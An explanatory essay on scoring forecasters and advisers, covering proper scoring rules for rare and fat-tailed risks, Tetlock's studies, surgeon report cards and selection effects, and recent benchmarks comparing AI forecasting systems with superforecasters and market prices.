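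The 3/n rule also assumes that failures are independent. A faulty software update could affect the whole fleet on the same day, and millions of uneventful miles before the update would provide little evidence about that risk.

### Scoring a one-in-a-thousand event

An adviser could instead give a probability for each rare failure, and the client could score those forecasts. Suppose a foundry has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going bankrupt during an order, but the adviser says 1 in 100,000. The table compares that forecast with an accurate one.

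| | Says 1 in 1,000 | Says 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if bankrupt | 0.998 | 0.99998 |
| Brier score if not | 0.000001 | almost 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.000999 | 0.001000 |
| Log score if bankrupt | −6.9 | −11.5 |
| Log score if not | −0.001 | −0.00001 |
| Expected log score | −0.0079 | −0.0115 |

The Brier penalty is tiny, as in the earlier example of an understated bankruptcy risk, and the expected score worsens by about one millionth. Under the log score, the expected loss is 0.0036, as much as for giving a fair coin a 54% chance of heads. A client who cares about rare disasters can also score them separately, so that ordinary deliveries don't outweigh them.

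But the log score can't reveal the error until a foundry goes bankrupt. There is a 37% chance of no bankruptcies in 1,000 orders, in which case the consultant who understated the risk gets the better score under both rules. The firm needs about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bankruptcy, which is the 3/n rule in reverse.

Clients can also design a rule for a particular kind of rare event, and MacKay describes one for earthquakes. A forecaster who gives probability q receives 1 − q, plus the natural logarithm of q if an earthquake happens. That logarithm is negative, so it is a penalty. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the normal payment by almost a tenth, but reduces the penalty in an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. The rule is proper, but it has the same weakness as the log score, because a forecaster who ignores the risk will look slightly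 better than an honest one until an earthquake happens.

### The dispute over extreme losses

Even a correct probability may not be enough if the size of the loss varies enormously. This is the main point in a dispute between Nassim Taleb, who made the case for skin in the game described earlier, and Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting tournaments.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, argue that forecasting scores are unsuitable for events such as pandemics and wars. Deaths in such events are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. In the usual model, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. If α is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite, so the average of past losses never converges, however long the record. Taleb and his co-authors put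 pandemics in this group.

Averages are unreliable even when they exist. If α is about 1.13, which roughly means that 20% of cases account for 80% of the total, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 people's heights. Pasquale Cirillo, in his part of the review *Forecasting* (2020), suggests treating anything with an α of 2.5 or less as unpredictable in practice.

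Tournaments avoid this difficulty by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a war will kill more than a given number of people. Taleb and colleagues accept that the Brier score suits such questions, but they object that the answers don't show how bad the event will be. They call the use of tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade".

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, put the objection in a formula. Let K be a threshold and P(x) the chance of a loss greater than x. The contribution of losses above K to the expected loss is

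K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

The first part is the threshold multiplied by the probability of exceeding it, and the second is the expected loss beyond the threshold. Suppose a consultant correctly gives a 1% chance that a supply failure will cost the pump maker more than $1 million. The first part is $10,000. The second part is $5,000 if α is 3, $100,000 if α is 1.1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. The firm's expected loss therefore differs across the three cases, even though the consultant's forecast and expected Brier score are the same.

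Small errors in a probability can also hide large errors in the size of a loss. If α is 0.5, overstating the chance of a given loss tenfold is equivalent to misjudging its size by a factor of 100.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organisers wanted to improve intelligence analysts' judgments about the near future, so they chose questions that would be settled soon and that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". They also concede that nobody had tested whether their selection and training produced teams that could cope with extreme risks, and that it might take centuries to learn whose probabilities for such events were well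 calibrated. They agree that extreme losses call for other measures, such as forecasts of the whole range of outcomes and the log score.

Tetlock and his co-authors counter that nobody can avoid judging probabilities. Taleb's side recommends precaution against disasters that could spread through a whole society, but accepts that some warnings are frivolous. Separating those from the serious ones requires judging how likely each disaster is. Without that judgment, anybody with a frightening enough story could stop a technology. Tetlock's side gives genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples.

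They add that more accurate forecasters can give the same protection with fewer false alarms. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch 84% of real threats raise a false alarm in half of the cases where there is no threat, while ordinary forecasters who catch as many do so in two thirds of those cases. Better forecasts of small events could also give early warning of large ones, as when minor naval clashes precede a war.

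Taleb and colleagues, unpersuaded, ask for proof that raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. They also note that the chance of crossing a threshold can fall while the expected loss beyond it rises, if bad events become rarer but much worse. When Tetlock's side challenged Taleb to publish the results of his own strategy for profiting from market crashes, Taleb's side replied that qualified investors can already see them, and that a single track record proves nothing about a mathematical claim. They add that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in the 2008 crash.

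Taleb's side is right that a good score on ordinary yes-or-no questions does not measure the size of extreme losses, and Tetlock's side doesn't claim that it does. They still disagree about whether better forecasts of ordinary events help people avoid disasters, and neither side offers evidence from actual decisions. The answer may depend on whether common and rare failures have the same causes. Fewer road injuries probably mean fewer road deaths, but it is much less clear that someone who forecasts naval skirmishes well can also judge the risk of a world war.

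The pump maker can avoid part of the problem by limiting what it could lose. If it never pays a foundry a deposit of more than $50,000 and keeps enough spare castings to cover a bankruptcy, the size of the loss no longer varies much, and it mainly needs to know how likely a bankruptcy is. A government preparing for a pandemic can't limit its losses this way, so it would do better to study the sizes of past pandemics, as Taleb and his co-authors recommend, than to rely on anyone's Brier score.

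## What happened when human advisers were scored?

The forecasting tournaments that Taleb attacked grew out of an earlier study with much less flattering results. Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock asked 284 economists, political scientists, journalists and other experts for probabilities of future events, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. They made about 28,000 predictions. Gardner and Tetlock report that, on average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same.

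Some advisers did better than others, and Tetlock described the difference using Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehog", for someone who knows one big thing, and "fox", for someone who knows many. Hedgehogs explained most events with one favourite idea, were quicker to call things certain or impossible, and did worse than guessing. Foxes drew on many ideas, often changed direction in the middle of an explanation, and beat guessing by a modest margin, though formal statistical models did better than all the advisers. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information made no difference to accuracy.

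The economist John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs in the same exchange. He argued that economists mostly give conditional advice, such as how much less people will work if a government raises their taxes, and that a few firm principles work better for such advice than a mixture of theories. His example was Milton Friedman, who correctly argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. But Cochrane chose that example already knowing the outcome, and a complete list of hedgehogs' policy forecasts might show a much worse record.

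Tetlock's study couldn't show whether scoring improves advice, because the experts knew their scores wouldn't affect their reputations. He had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, and he announced no winners or losers.

In a tournament that the US intelligence community began in 2011, five research teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on more than 200 questions it had chosen, on topics from oil prices to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. According to Tetlock and colleagues, its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86% of its daily forecasts and beat the plain average of a comparison group by 60%. Better recruits, training in probability, and work in teams or betting markets each improved accuracy by roughly 10%, while better ways of combining the forecasts improved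 it by about 35%.

The comparison group also took part in the tournament, so these figures measure the value of training, teamwork and statistics. They can't show the effect of being scored.

Keeping score let the project find its best forecasters. Each year it put the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. They didn't fall back towards the average, as some experts the project consulted had expected and as lucky winners would. In the second year they beat the accuracy targets that the organisers had set for the fourth. Their new teammates and the title "superforecaster" may have helped them, but skill also seems to last among ordinary participants. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people over two years, found individual differences "surprisingly consistent over time".

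### Answering for results or for reasoning

In its fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015, the project tested the effect of scoring more directly. Many psychologists believed that judging people on results would make them anxious and less open to new evidence, and that it was better to judge how they reasoned. The 1,850 participants could make forecasts on up to 137 questions. Forecasters in the three main groups were randomly assigned what they would be held accountable for.

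The first group was accountable for results. Its members received a Brier score whenever one of their questions was settled, and could see how they ranked. The second group was accountable for reasoning and received a monthly mark out of 100. Half of the mark rewarded habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. Trained forecasters determined the other half by rating the participants' written explanations. The third group was accountable for results and reasoning equally.

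All three groups had the same 90 minutes of training and learned how their questions turned out. The table gives the Brier score of each group's averaged forecast, halved to match the scale used here. It also shows how often reading one of the group's explanations led someone to change a forecast.

| Group answered for | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.14 | 8.2% |
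| Both | 0.15 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.165 | 10.6% |

The people held accountable for their reasoning were the most persuasive but the least accurate. When readers changed their forecasts, they improved them 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. A client who hired advisers for the quality of their explanations would have favoured the least accurate group.

The groups began the season about equally accurate, and the gap appeared on later questions. One explanation is that people judged on their reasoning stick to standard practice, while people judged on results try things and keep what works. Forecasters in every group who reported following the training more closely were also more accurate, so the standard practice wasn't bad in itself. The gap between individual forecasters was small, at about 0.01. The project tried only one way of scoring reasoning, and another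 might have done better.

Another group was not held accountable for anything and scored 0.205, far worse than the others. This is the closest the experiment came to comparing scored advisers with unscored ones, but the project did not assign people to that group at random. It recruited them separately, through press coverage, and gave them no training. The lack of training probably explains little of the gap, because people held accountable for results did about as well without training as with it. Differences in who was recruited could explain more.

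The main comparison still gives some support to the idea that a score can partly replace a stake. These volunteers had no clients or licences to lose, but being scored on results made them somewhat more accurate than being marked on their reasoning.

### Accurate analysts without a scorecard

Professional analysts have more at stake than volunteers. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached numbers to their forecasts in internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports.

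They did far better than Tetlock's experts. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.24 for quoting the base rate every time, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The 0.074 average excludes forecasts too vague to score. It rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included forecasts with unclear outcomes, and to 0.097 when they counted forecasts that used words such as "might" as 50%.

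The analysts had achieved this without systematic feedback on their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the reason may be that analysts have a stake in their judgments, since they have to defend each one to their managers and to sceptical officials, who remember serious mistakes. Tetlock's experts were anonymous and did not face this pressure.

The same pressure may have made the analysts too cautious. Events they called 75% likely happened more often than that, and the caution was greater on subjects that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes had to score a large number of forecasts to detect this, but much of it was then easy to correct. Reading 75% as 90%, 90% as certain, and making similar changes down the scale cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, they worked out the correction from the same forecasts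 they tested it on, and they warn other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own records.

Tetlock and Mellers replied in *Judging political judgment* (2014) that the comparison with Tetlock's experts was unfair. Many of the experts' forecasts looked five years ahead or more, while 96% of the Canadian ones covered less than a year. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0.01 or better, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The best tournament teams had reached similar scores over similar periods.

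Tetlock and Mellers also doubted that anyone can judge a question's difficulty after the answer is known. The question of whether Chinese and Japanese forces will clash fatally by a certain date looks easy once the date has passed without a clash, but one nervous officer might have changed the answer. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a later study of 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. The analysts were as accurate on the key judgments that headed their reports as on the rest.

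The Canadian record shows that advisers with a stake but no scored track record can be very accurate, and that their employers would have known little about that accuracy without scoring. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations still don't track their accuracy.

### When states scored heart surgeons

Surgeons can do harm by trying to improve their scores, because they choose whom to operate on, while forecasters can't do much harm this way when they don't control the events they predict. In December 1990, New York began publishing report cards that listed each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been. It added individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon death rates in November of that year.

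Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) asked in *Is More Information Better?* whether surgeons had responded by avoiding sicker patients. They used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to follow nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients and almost a million bypass patients from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill each patient was by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

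The design relies on hospitals having little say over which heart attack patients they admit, because a heart attack is an emergency. Bypass surgery is usually planned, and a surgeon can decline to operate. If report cards led surgeons to choose healthier patients, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania should have become healthier than those in other states, while heart attack patients followed the national trend. The table shows how the average cost of earlier hospital care changed between 1990 and 1994.

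| Patients | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass surgery | −7.0% | +0.1% |

After allowing for other differences between hospitals and states, Dranove and colleagues estimate that report cards shifted bypass surgery toward healthier patients, who were on average about 4% to 5% less ill by this measure. More heart attack patients had bypass surgery than before, but the whole increase was among people who had not been in hospital the previous year.

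Patients who had been in hospital the previous year did worse. The share readmitted with heart failure within a year of a heart attack rose by about two percentage points, compared with an average of around 9% for all heart attack patients. The share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.4 points, from a typical rate of 5.5%. One version of the analysis found that their death rate also rose by about 0.8 points, but another found no clear change. Healthier patients gained slightly, and hospital spending rose by 3% to 4%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years.

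The published scores alone would have led to the opposite conclusion. The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier New York studies had found a similar fall and credited better care, but Dranove and colleagues think the main reason was that the patients were healthier.

In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to these surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

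### Can a fairer score solve the problem?

New York and Pennsylvania used detailed clinical data to adjust their figures for patients' conditions. Such adjustment is the usual answer to the objection that scores penalize surgeons for taking harder cases, but Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why it may not have been enough.

Surgeons can see differences between patients that the database doesn't record. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes even though one is much weaker, and a surgeon who turns away the weaker one gets a better score because the risk adjustment doesn't account for that difference.

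A poor surgeon also has a reason to avoid sick patients even if the adjustment is accurate. Skill probably matters most in the hardest cases. On healthy patients almost any surgeon gets good results, so a poor surgeon who sticks to them is difficult to tell from a good one.

Even a risk adjustment that is right on average leaves the surgeon exposed to bad luck. Suppose a surgeon can operate on 20 very ill patients, each with a 15% chance of dying, or 20 healthier ones, each with a 1% chance. A perfect adjustment allows for three deaths in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so neither group should hurt the surgeon's score on average. But the number of deaths typically varies by chance by about 1.6 in the first group and only 0.4 in the second. A surgeon who dreads finishing at the bottom of a public list will prefer the second group. This harm comes from the stake that publication attaches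 to the score, so a better formula wouldn't remove it.

Some evidence points the other way. Poorly rated New York hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated ones gained market share. The sickest heart attack patients in the two states also became more likely to be treated at teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. Dranove and colleagues had data for only the first few years, and weak surgeons might improve or give up bypass surgery over a longer period. Their measure of illness is also crude, because a patient can be very sick without having been in hospital. When they compared the two states with only three neighbouring states, the harm to sicker patients was still statistically clear, but the rise in spending was not.

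Publishing the scores seems to matter for both the good and the bad effects. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) describes two studies in which hospitals and surgeons with public report cards improved their care but also selected patients to improve their scores. If publication does matter, a state that kept the scores private could not expect the same improvement in care.

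A more promising change is to score a hospital on everyone who arrives with an illness, whether or not they have an operation. A hospital can't improve that score by declining to operate, unless the patient is better off without surgery. California and Wisconsin already published figures of this kind. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that hospitals there had changed whom they operated on, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. These figures used cruder data, and California's had started only in 1994, so this is weak evidence in favor of the change.

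### Do listeners use the record?

A score can influence an adviser only if somebody pays attention to it. Experiments suggest that people do when they are shown the adviser's mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues told people about two witnesses to a car accident, one sure of the facts and one less sure. People at first believed the confident witness more. According to the British Psychological Society's account, they found the less confident witness more credible after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether a witness had been sure only when there was good reason to be.

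Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with advice that people could use to win money. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-length picture. Some advisers were about 95% sure of their estimates and others about 30% sure. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants saw the true weight after each one.

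When participants could see the advisers' errors, confidence increased the influence of accurate advisers and reduced that of inaccurate ones. In a second experiment, participants either got no feedback or had to pay for it, and confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were right. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying information about the adviser's past performance. If the pump maker had to spend an afternoon tracking down its consultant's record, it might not bother when the consultant sounded sure.

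Nathan Meikle, who co-wrote *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), found that people who expressed too much confidence through their manner remained the most trusted even after the truth came out, according to the Mendoza College of Business (2018). A confident manner may be hard to hold against an adviser because, like a pundit's "might", it contains no definite claim that could turn out false.

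Feedback is rarely so convenient outside the laboratory. Dranove and colleagues note that some surveys of patients and doctors suggest surgical report cards have little effect on their decisions. Many customers never looked at the public website listing financial advisers' misconduct. But even a record with few readers can matter if the right people read it. Insurers and groups of large employers used hospital death rates to choose hospitals and doctors for their networks. The surgeons evidently believed someone was reading their report cards, because they changed which patients they accepted.

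### Why media and firms rarely ask

People who pay for advice seldom want track records, which is odd if records are useful. Gardner and Tetlock retell an example from the Second World War, when Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel prize, found that the US army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and told his superiors. They replied that the commanding general already knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

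Robin Hanson, who had failed to sell firms on internal betting markets, suggested in a reply that people want several things from an adviser, and that accuracy may be a minor one. Readers enjoy a pundit's wit and like to quote someone their friends have also read. A well-known pundit with a clear philosophy also gives them a side to belong to, and hedgehogs do this better than foxes because they are easier to classify. Academics win more praise for mastering difficult methods than for making a simple forecast that turns out to be right.

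Hanson thinks managers may have good reason to avoid accurate forecasts. A team works hardest on a deadline it might or might not meet, so a forecast that the project is almost certain to be late could delay it further. A manager also needs allies to start a large project and keep it going, and allies don't want fresh doubts every month. If the project fails, a written record of warnings from respected colleagues would help others decide whom to blame.

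Mandel and Barnes mention several reasons why intelligence agencies might not score their analysts: some analysts dislike putting numbers on their judgments, agencies don't record what happened afterwards, and there is some fear of what a scorecard might show.

Hanson thinks track records will work only once people respect them, so he would like it to be shameful to disagree in public and then refuse to bet on the outcome, just as arriving late is shameful in some cultures. He would start by changing the laws against gambling that stand in the way.

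His account is plausible, but he supports it mostly with anecdotes and analogies, and some firms may simply have doubted that his markets were worth the trouble. If he is right, cheaper track records would change less than their supporters hope, because a manager who doesn't want to know the chance of missing a deadline won't want a forecast even if it's free.

### Automatic scorekeeping

Keeping good records also takes a lot of work and money. Before anyone could score the Canadian forecasts, the analysts and their manager had to sort 3,881 judgments into predictions and other statements. Outside experts then had to find out what had happened in each case. Two of them agreed on 90% of a sample of 50, but about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague to mark as simply right or wrong. Tetlock and Mellers put the cost of the US tournament at about $5 million a year, though that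 is a tiny fraction of an intelligence budget of well over $5 billion.

AI could do much of this clerical work. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes a browser tool that would show a public figure's record beside their latest statement. The tool would collect the person's past statements, pick out factual claims, predictions and promises, and use a language model to check each one. It would then combine the results into separate ratings, so a reader could see, for example, that a chief executive was reliable about finance but regularly promised products sooner than they arrived.

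Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars. At the prices it quotes for the best models, checking 1,000 claims at 5,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) would cost $50 to $500. That is too much for one curious reader, but a newspaper could easily afford it and share the result with all its readers.

Vague claims are harder to score. Forethought suggests listing the plausible meanings and taking a weighted average. A pundit who says something "could" happen might then be scored as having said about 50%, and would end up with a mediocre record but no clear failures. On disputed subjects, users could choose which sources to trust, but people on opposite sides might then see different ratings for the same politician.

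People would also adapt to the tool, perhaps by saying only dull, safe things or deleting predictions that turned out wrong, so Forethought would track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It expects the social problems to be harder than the technical ones. Readers may not care enough to use the tool, and people with bad ratings will attack it, sue its makers or set up rival tools that rate them more favourably.

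Reliability tracking is much less developed than its description might suggest. Forethought says that early prototypes exist but gives no accuracy figures. Separately, a developer has begun to automate the research group Arb's assessment of predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The developer reported promising preliminary results, without error rates, and hoped to publish reports on individual thinkers and a ranking of many more.

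The people who responded to that announcement wanted safeguards first. One asked for a database with the exact wording of every prediction, or at least a large random sample. Another warned against choosing people already famous for their AI forecasts, and admitted being tempted to nominate an opponent who would look bad.

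## What do the records of AI advisers show so far?

AI systems avoid several of the problems that make people hard to score. A pundit can say "might" or stay silent, but an AI forecaster will put a probability on any question and can answer thousands in a day. Rival systems can answer the same questions, so none gains by choosing easy ones. A tester can also ask a system the same question twice, changing one piece of information in between, which doesn't work with a person who remembers the first answer.

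The slow part of scoring forecasts is writing good questions and finding out what happened. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave both jobs to language models that could search the web. The models suggested questions based on 2,500 pieces of text, mostly recent news articles, with answers that would be known in the last months of 2025. Other models gave each question an exact deadline and definition, then threw out any that looked trivial, ambiguous or hard to check. This reduced about 14,000 suggestions to 1,499 questions, such as whether at least eight new F-16 fighters would have arrived in Bulgaria by the end of the year.

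In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke the tie on the 131 questions where they disagreed. An expert forecaster then checked 100 questions by hand and found two wrong answers and two flawed questions that the models should have thrown out. The manual checks took 13 minutes each on average, so one person would have needed about 325 hours to settle the whole set.

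The models had the most trouble confirming that an obscure event had not happened. One question asked whether the United States would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini copies got it wrong because they took a lack of search results to mean the answer was no.

Gemini 3 Pro also made the best forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.134. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179. About 29% of the questions settled as yes, and forecasting that rate every time would have scored 0.207. The models therefore had some ability to tell which questions would settle as yes, but their average forecasts were all too high, between 37% and 42%. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always settled as no.

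Copies of Gemini 3 Pro settled the questions, which may have helped its score because they could share its misconceptions. But only about two in a hundred of their answers were wrong, so this could explain most of Gemini's lead over GPT-5 only if Gemini had confidently made nearly all the same mistakes when forecasting.

### Testing on the past

Testing a system on questions that have already been settled is faster than waiting for answers, but the results are less trustworthy. The system may have read about the outcome in its training data, and telling it to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. A web search may return an article written after the event, or an older page that has since been updated. Hindsight also affects the choice of questions, because people write about the bank that collapsed and forget the others that looked just as shaky and survived. A developer can also try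 many versions of a system on the same questions and publish the best result.

Small leaks matter because the differences between systems are small. A system that would score 0.16 on past questions with no leaked answers would improve to about 0.152 if the answers to 5% of them had leaked. That improvement is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which scored 0.155 in the test by Bosse and colleagues.

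When Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of 2025, some of the questions in the forecasting test by Bosse and colleagues may already have been resolved. They gave the model the evidence that GPT-5 had collected in October, along with a false October date. The test is fair as long as the model's training data ended before the events.

ForecastBench and FutureEval, the two main public contests for AI forecasters, require systems to submit their forecasts before the event, so nobody can leak the answer.

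### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's ForecastBench has two types of question. Software generates the "dataset" questions from public records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The "market" questions come from betting markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd has already put a probability on each event. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because dataset questions reward looking up large amounts of data, which suits a language model.

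The best system came from a company called Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is irrelevant or old. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability.

The superforecasters still had the best overall score, so the institute tested whether their lead could be luck. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a system as accurate as the superforecasters would fall at least that far behind 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all well above the usual threshold of 0.05. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a test with too little data also produces one. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time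 a named system had done so. On an early leaderboard for dataset questions only, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

Later that month, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* pointed out that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024. The AI systems had two more years to improve and were answering different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to make them comparable, but it warned in its announcement that this method becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are a large part of how they normally beat other people. It thought some market questions were really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

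Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the institute concedes the main point about the old forecasts. The result of a new comparison is harder to predict. Superforecasters could now use AI for their research, and many already do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also reports a concern that AI developers get many attempts while the humans had one. As with any long ranking, some of the top entries will be there by luck.

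The institute planned another round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if the superforecasters again answer only once, and would prefer a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the crowd's probability, or "price", from ten days before the forecasts are due, so an entrant could submit that price as its own forecast. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

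In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (August 2026) used 423,396 settled market forecasts to test which of 527 entries had forecast better than the market price. Each entry had at least 50 settled questions. For each question, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the entry's, then averaged the differences for each entry. To see how much of each average could be luck, Dominus randomly resampled the entry's questions 2,000 times.

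With 527 tests, some entries will seem to beat the market by chance alone. Dominus therefore used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The test compared those 442 with the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one ForecastBench had supplied, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe them as worse than the price "they were shown". The newer price is more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so even an exact copy of the supplied price would do worse than it. In a simpler comparison with the supplied price, Dominus found that 204 of 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have done by copying it. The other 69 did better, but that count doesn't account for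 luck.

The table uses ForecastBench's index, 100 × (1 − √b), where b is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. A perfect forecaster gets 100.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 72.3 |
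| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The institute ran its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. The models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% when they didn't have the price, and did far better when they did. But they would have scored higher still by repeating the price unchanged, so their own judgment made the forecasts worse.

These test models lack the search tools of the leading entries, so the result doesn't mean that AI forecasters have no skill beyond following the market price. Bosse and colleagues gave their models no market prices, and the models still beat the base rate comfortably using web research. But whether a system relies on market prices still matters to the pump maker, because no betting market covers its foundries' delivery dates. A system that earned its record by staying close to market prices would have no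 price to follow there.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters come closest to being exceptions. On average, Cassi's Brier score was better than the market's by 0.022 and the superforecasters' score was better than the market's by 0.017, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is convincing for the superforecasters, whom Tetlock's team had picked for their accuracy years earlier, but less so for Cassi, which had drawn attention by coming top on largely the same market questions. Excluding the clearly worse entries leaves 90, and about two of those would look this good by chance alone.

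The superforecasters' result also rests on only 57 settled market questions, which the p-value treats as independent.

### How parity and failure to beat the price can both be true

The July finding compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the August one compares both with the market. Suppose a trade bulletin publishes the odds that each foundry will deliver on time, and two consultants report those odds with small changes. Their scores will be nearly the same. The pump maker could correctly call them statistically indistinguishable and still not know whether either can add anything to the bulletin.

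Much the same happens on ForecastBench's market questions. The superforecasters could see the prices too, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." In half of the market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for anyone to improve on it. Cassi's lead over the market differs from the superforecasters' lead by only 0.005, far too small a difference to show which is more accurate with so few human forecasts. Parity here means that a good AI system and a good human are both about as accurate as a well-informed crowd, and perhaps slightly more accurate.

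Dominus also found that comparing index scores from different dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. New questions had made the pool harder, which lowers everyone's index. This doesn't affect the ranking on any given day, but someone who compared April's human figure with August's AI figure would wrongly conclude that the humans were far ahead. Dominus found little support, however, for one version of Good Judgment's complaint. Judging by the prices alone, the market price was about as hard to beat on the humans' questions as on the AI systems' questions. Allowing for the difference between the two sets of questions changed the humans' lead over the market from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

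The other evidence about beating the market price is thin. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI only matched the market, and for one forecast it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Federal Reserve cut rates, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. The test covered few decisions, because the Federal Reserve normally meets only eight times a year. It also used past decisions, though the newspaper took precautions against leaks of the outcomes.

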